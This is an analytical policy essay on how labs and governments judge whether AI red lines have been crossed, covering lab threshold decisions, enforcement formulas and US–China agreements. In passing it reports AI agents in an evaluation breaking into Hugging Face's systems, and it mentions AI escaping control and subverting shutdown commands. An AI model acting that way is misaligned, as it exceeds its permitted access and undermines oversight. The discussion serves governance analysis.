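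That evidence fits the first definition better, although it is unclear how many systems count as "many", a word about as vague as Obama's "whole bunch". OpenAI could decide whether the definition was met because it wrote the definition, ran the tests and judged them sufficient. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have accepted every result and still argued that two systems, a browser and an operating system, are not "many".

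The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect ordinary use, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreign government that bought a subscription and ran its own tests would mostly meet refusals, and so would tend to underestimate the model's capabilities. OpenAI gave the British testers a version without those refusals a week before release.

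### How much AI research does AI do?

Some members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Companies have published several relevant figures, which seem to support different conclusions.

The highest figures are for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share overstates AI's role in research, because much of the value lies in deciding what to build and judging whether it worked. A researcher who thinks for a day and then has Claude write a thousand lines of code has still done most of the thinking.

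Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate. If those models tend to give AI too much credit for joint work, the estimated share is too high, although a constant bias would not by itself explain such a steep rise.

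The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose AI leads five jobs that take one hour each, and people lead five that take nine hours each. AI leads half the jobs but only a tenth of the hours. A law that banned AI from leading most AI research would have to specify whether "most" refers to jobs or hours.

Neither figure measures the speed of research as a whole. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by the formula in the previous section. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people spend time checking what Claude does. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

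Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured the speed of AI research directly and found no significant acceleration in the process as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it, according to its October report on Gemini 4 Argon. Decrypt reported that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

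In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the practice as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. In that sense, every leading company does it. The intelligence recursion that proponents of MAIM fear is far narrower, because it involves no human help.

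These statements can all be true. AI might lead a quarter of the work at one company, while at another it does a lot without changing the overall pace, because experiments still have to wait for chips. It could also be a major factor in steady progress if progress would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later models than Argon in mind. But his explanation differs in emphasis from the one his laboratory gave weeks earlier, and the two were given under different incentives. An executive has reason to present a company as fast-moving, while a laboratory has reason to avoid finding a large acceleration in a safety report, because that could oblige it to add safeguards.

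Even researchers who accept the same measurement disagree about what follows from it. Anthropic estimated that to double the overall pace of progress, the gain in staff productivity would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed with its model Claude Mythos, or about 40-fold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. It puts the equivalent figure in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project at about eight times.

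Suppose that overall progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which researchers work. If they worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's assumption, 1.6 times on the forecasters' and 1.8 times on Redwood's. A red line at a 50 per cent speed-up in progress would then be crossed on the last two assumptions but not on Anthropic's, and a better survey of Anthropic's staff could not settle whether the company had crossed it.

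*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence cannot adequately measure the automation of AI research. It notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes indicators that would be harder to misread than benchmark scores, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a research budget goes to capital instead of staff. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could check the 26 per cent figure, but a rival government could still doubt them because Anthropic had invited them.

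### When Anthropic could not rule out a crossing

Anthropic first acted on unclear evidence about one of its own thresholds in May 2025. Its policy called for stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, once a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had ruled out this capability for every earlier model. When it released Claude Opus 4, it said it had not established that the model had the capability, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections.

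This put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. American analysts did something similar over Iraq, but a mistake here would do far less harm. Suppose extra safeguards do 10 units of good if a model is dangerous and 1 unit of harm whether it is or not. If the model is harmless, they do 1 further unit of harm by turning away legitimate users. The threshold formula then gives 18 per cent, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify the safeguards. Halting development might do 7 units of harm either way instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 73 per cent.

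About a week before the release, Anthropic changed its policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Critics objected that the company had lowered the requirement just before it would have applied. Anthropic said the change clarified which attackers the standard covered.

A second threshold, for AI research, would be crossed if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. By February 2026 the company's automated tests no longer helped to determine this, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of them. Anthropic's engineers had also used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. So the company surveyed 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought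 the model could already do it.

Anthropic went back to the five respondents who had given the worrying answers. It said these answers were inconsistent with some of their others, such as their doubts that the model could handle a week-long task. It then reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the threshold was within reach. The follow-up questions may have been fair, but critics pointed out that Anthropic had not questioned the other eleven again. Because it rechecked only the worrying answers, their number could only fall. The company acknowledged that such assessments would become much more ambiguous. It still published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

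Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, and turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. The company said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had taken precautions when in doubt, but because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for persuading others to act.

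Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Anthropic first assessed whether AI could replace a junior researcher, and later whether it had doubled the pace of progress. A model might be able to replace a junior researcher long before it doubles the pace of progress. There is a good argument for the change, since speed is closer to what people fear than whether AI can do a particular job. But a company will invite suspicion if it changes the question when the old one becomes hard to answer "no", even if the new question is better.

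### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI also treated doubt as a reason for precautions. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cyber capability, the level below Critical. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

OpenAI declared that the model had crossed the threshold, but then disagreed with critics about what it had promised to do in that case. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

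In August 2026, early tests of Astra raised the same doubt about the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and invited government agencies to test the model. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had met the threshold. The doubt lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI accepted some delay during that time.

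The company also paused some training for two weeks because agents taking part in a hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. The break-in was more persuasive than a score could have been, because nobody could say that the conditions were artificial.

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability had barely changed since the first version of its framework in December 2023, but the consequences of meeting it had. The 2023 version allowed further development only if safeguards brought a model's risk down to High or below. A revision in April 2025 replaced that post-safeguard risk score with a judgment of whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards did, and said it would release the model with limits on access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

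The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list of risks the framework tracks, and let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics thought the second change allowed OpenAI to follow the least careful company. OpenAI answered that its other rules would cover persuasion. It also said it would relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

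## Would contested evidence about AI leave the same room for inaction?

When Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell whether a model had crossed one of their own thresholds, they usually took precautions, which were a fairly small burden. A government that had threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project would take a far bigger risk by acting on uncertain evidence. It could cite that uncertainty to explain holding back, much as governments did over Syria, Iran and Pakistan. But it might also fear that a rival with superintelligence would dominate it permanently, and leaders with that fear may not wait for good evidence.

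### Why doubt could excuse inaction again

President Reagan could keep certifying that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear bomb because nobody had settled what "possess" meant. Governments argued about chlorine even though a treaty defined chemical weapons. A red line at fully automated AI research, or an "intelligence recursion", would leave even more to interpretation because no treaty defines it.

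Specialists would disagree about AI too, and about more than they did in 1979. The scientists who studied the double flash knew what a nuclear explosion looks like and argued over one odd signal. AI specialists have no earlier case to compare with, because nobody has seen a superintelligence emerge. A minister who wants to wait could find a serious researcher who thinks the danger is years away.

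Most of the evidence would be secret. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6 per cent of which came with a published safety report. Spies might know much more, but a government that published their findings could show the rival how they gained access. Outsiders would therefore find it very hard to check a government's claim that it lacked sufficient evidence.

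A training run also leaves no victims. The casualties at Ghouta forced governments to respond within days, but a government that suspected a forbidden AI project could leave the question open for months without the public noticing. Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel, since nobody died when it enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and two presidents let years go by.

Finally, attacking a project in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war. Even governments that had no doubt Russia was using chemical agents in Ukraine only imposed sanctions. An accusation could also upset other dealings between Washington and Beijing. They agreed in September 2026 to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their tariff truce appears to depend on a mid-December meeting in Miami,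 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Carter had a similar reason not to accuse Israel, whose peace with Egypt he had brokered six months earlier.

Enforcing red lines on AI faces another obstacle that the weapons cases mostly lacked. American companies are automating AI research as fast as they can, whereas the United States was not using chemical weapons in Syria. If Washington found that a Chinese laboratory had gone too far, Beijing could apply the same test to Anthropic or Google. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, suggests that governments may let their own firms continue pursuing superintelligence because they fear hurting their chance of winning. Such a government would be reluctant to announce a standard that its own firms might fail.

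### Known addresses and secret attacks

Responsibility for crossing an AI red line would usually be easier to establish than responsibility for the 1979 flash or a cyberattack, because a large data centre is hard to hide and has an address, an owner and a power supply.

Some doubt would remain about who was responsible. A Chinese company might train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, though AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict such access. It could also be unclear whether a company was acting for its government. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and must assist it on request. An American analyst might therefore treat any big Chinese project as a government one, and would sometimes be wrong. But the main dispute would be over what a known building was being used for.

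A government that attacked secretly would also need less proof. In April 2013 American officials wanted an airtight case partly because they had to persuade allies and the public, whose doubts probably lost Obama some support that year. Such doubts would hardly matter to a government secretly corrupting a rival's training data, because it would not have to persuade a parliament first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, since that is already their job.

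Secret sabotage may not achieve much, however. Abecassis expects developers to notice tampering, because they track a model's performance closely during training, and they can then go back to an earlier saved version. He writes that even the Stuxnet worm probably hit only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small.

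### When a small chance seems enough

The enforcement threshold, p* = (L + K) / (G + L), shows why fear of permanent defeat matters so much. G, the gain from attacking after a real crossing, depends on how bad defeat would be and how likely the attack is to prevent it. Suppose leaders value avoiding defeat at 1,000, L, the harm of hitting an innocent project, is 20, and K, the loss from attacking whether or not the project is innocent, is 40.

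| Chance that the attack prevents defeat | G | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 20 | 1.50 |

In the first row, leaders should attack when they are only 6 per cent sure. Suppose they receive ten warnings, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right, and attack every time. On average, they stop one real bid for dominance, for a net gain of 960, and hit nine harmless projects, for a loss of 60 each. By their own reckoning they gain 420 overall, although nine of the ten attacks were mistakes.

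With a threshold that low, the main worry becomes that governments will attack projects that crossed no red line, rather than that crossings will go unpunished. The threshold is also that low only if rivals do not retaliate against mistaken attacks. If such an attack might start a war, raising L to 500, the threshold in the first row rises from 6 to 36 per cent.

In the lower rows, fear alone doesn't justify an attack. If sabotage only delays a project, G may be small even when the stakes are enormous, and a rational government would hold back. But leaders who conclude that small attacks are useless may turn to bigger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Abecassis thinks uncertainty on this scale could make leaders more cautious or lead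 them to assume the worst.

Fear of being attacked first could lower the threshold further. Arnold describes leaders who reason that a rival will strike if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, and that they must therefore strike before it does. The formula counts doing nothing as zero. If doing nothing leaves a country open to an attack with an expected loss of A, and striking first would remove that danger, the threshold becomes

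p* = (L + K − A) / (G + L).

When A is 20, the threshold in the second row falls from 27 to 18 per cent. The rival can see that an attack has become more likely, so its own A rises and its threshold falls. This reasoning is weaker between nuclear powers, because a first strike on a data centre would not stop the other side from retaliating.

The attack on Iran in February 2026 is the nearest precedent for acting on a doubtful estimate of a rival's progress. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence of how Washington would treat China. I can't confidently predict from these cases whether leaders would act, because that depends on whether they come to believe that losing the race would be irreversible.

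### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The United States and China have announced several understandings about AI, but none defines what would count as crossing a red line. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

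Xinhua's official list does not define an incident either. It calls the technology "AI" throughout, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it would matter if someone had to decide whether a failure in an ordinary program was a "super intelligence" incident. On Iran, the same list at least names a forbidden act, developing nuclear weapons.

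The channel could still be useful because a government whose AI agents had escaped could warn the other government before it mistook the intrusion for an attack. That would reduce false alarms even without an agreed red line, but only if the other government believed the warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke found one line on the subject in China's official account, saying AI should remain "always under human control". Recursive self-improvement without human help might violate that principle, but neither government said so or threatened a penalty.

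The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific about military AI, but AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement differently at different points. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing one target, and the second might not. He did not say how much human involvement was enough, or whether an officer could approve a hundred targets in a minute. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether a human had taken part. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a secret project to build superintelligence would not breach it.

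### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in the US Congress comes closer to defining a crossing. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on it in September. It has not become law. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways:

- A system qualifies if it shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
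- A system also qualifies if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition sets a much lower bar than MAIM's, which requires AI to be vastly better than humans at nearly everything. But the first definition doesn't specify which humans, or how many tasks make a "broad range". Today's models match people at dozens of tasks and fail at dozens of others, so a prosecutor and a company could each list evidence for their side. They would also dispute whether a model could "easily be modified" to have abilities it has never shown. Nobody could safely run the decisive test for the second definition.

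The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has them. If so, companies have already crossed that line, and enforcing it would mean withdrawing existing products. The sponsors may accept this, since their bill would also pause advanced AI development. According to their summary, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents have already carried out such an attack by breaking into Hugging Face.

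The bill's penalties run up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. As with aid to Pakistan, officials who thought the penalty too harmful would have a reason to avoid making the finding that triggers it. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls, but it contains no threat to attack a foreign project.

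### Limits on chips, power or sites

Under Abecassis's 2025 proposal to draw the line at chip factories or large data centres, governments would not have to judge what a model can do. They might also be able to enforce that line without bombing, since Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful countries could block the fragile supply chains of the best AI hardware for months or years.

But size is becoming a worse guide to danger, as Arnold's DeepSeek example suggests. If developers doubled their efficiency every year, a 100-megawatt site could do after three years what took 800 megawatts at the start. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to keep lowering it, which would outlaw sites that were legal when companies built them. If they left it fixed, they could still verify compliance easily for years, but the limit would no longer prevent dangerous development.

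### Declared training runs and inspections

Alternatively, developers could declare their large training runs in advance and let inspectors compare the declarations with the records on site. Inspectors would then know how many chips a run used, what share of the site those chips made up, and how long the run used them. In the earlier worked example, only utilisation would remain uncertain, and the highest estimate of training compute would be twice the lowest instead of 22 times.

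Hendrycks and Khoja's 2025 essay recommends data-centre inspections and location verification, which checks where chips are. In one method, a chip would answer a coded request from a server at a known location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be no more than 750 kilometres away. Using several servers could narrow the area and expose some smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

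Inspectors learn what an attacker would want to know. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other", but a government may refuse inspectors whose reports would make its project easier to sabotage. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites since June 2025. Visits could also help a rival steal technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. That is plausible before anyone has attacked a data centre, but much less plausible afterwards. Even willing governments could open only the sites they had declared.

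### An outside body that can make findings

Governments that distrust each other's intelligence could let a third party decide whether a red line was crossed. Sanders and Casar propose a domestic version, a federal agency that would monitor advanced AI throughout its development with advice from a board of experts. An international body would need similar access to Chinese and American laboratories and the authority to name a violator.

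Some of the expertise exists. Thorbecke reports that Tencent's 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of the most serious risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. These tests are a useful start, but a rival government would note that the companies arranged them.

An international body can fail even when its investigators do good work, as happened in Syria. Russia used its veto to close one panel, and China and the United States have the same veto. Assad kept the panel's successor out of the country. Even the quickest attribution of a chlorine attack took 17 months, which would be too late if recursive self-improvement can produce superintelligence within months. An AI body would need permanent access to laboratories before any accusation, which is what governments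 are least likely to grant.

### Making the developer prove its innocence

Another approach would put the burden of proof on developers, as Anthropic did for itself with Claude Opus 4. The Sanders-Casar bill would apply a version of this approach nationally, pausing advanced AI development until a regulator set up a process for reviewing models. Officials who were unsure could then withhold approval without proving that a model was dangerous.

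This works reasonably well when a mistake delays a company by a few months. Between governments, it could repeat the error made over Iraq, which could not prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that rejected transparency, ignored milder sabotage and hardened its project would give others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But governments also keep secrets for ordinary reasons. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has crossed the line. It also thinks a guilty rival would refuse inspection 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one 80 per cent. A refusal should then raise its estimate only to 34 per cent.

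### Smaller penalties for weaker evidence

A government could also match its response to its confidence. If a modest penalty has a gain of 10, a harm of 1 to an innocent rival and a cost of 2, it is worth imposing at 27 per cent confidence. The attack in the third row of the table requires 86 per cent. The escalating sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja favour could work this way, with early steps that give the rival a chance to explain itself or stop.

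A mild penalty may not give the rival enough reason to stop, though. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that even a full attack might fail to deter. A country loses its project whether it halts the work or has it destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope. A penalty that only slows the project would deter even less. It resembles the restorative measures that Iklé criticised, which leave a cheater no worse off than if it had complied. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. That is a real cost, but a country that expects permanent dominance might gladly pay it.

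US chip restrictions already apply to China whether or not any Chinese laboratory is attempting a recursion, so they require no finding that one is. They may slow such a project, but they give China little reason to stay below a particular line, because doing so would not get them lifted.
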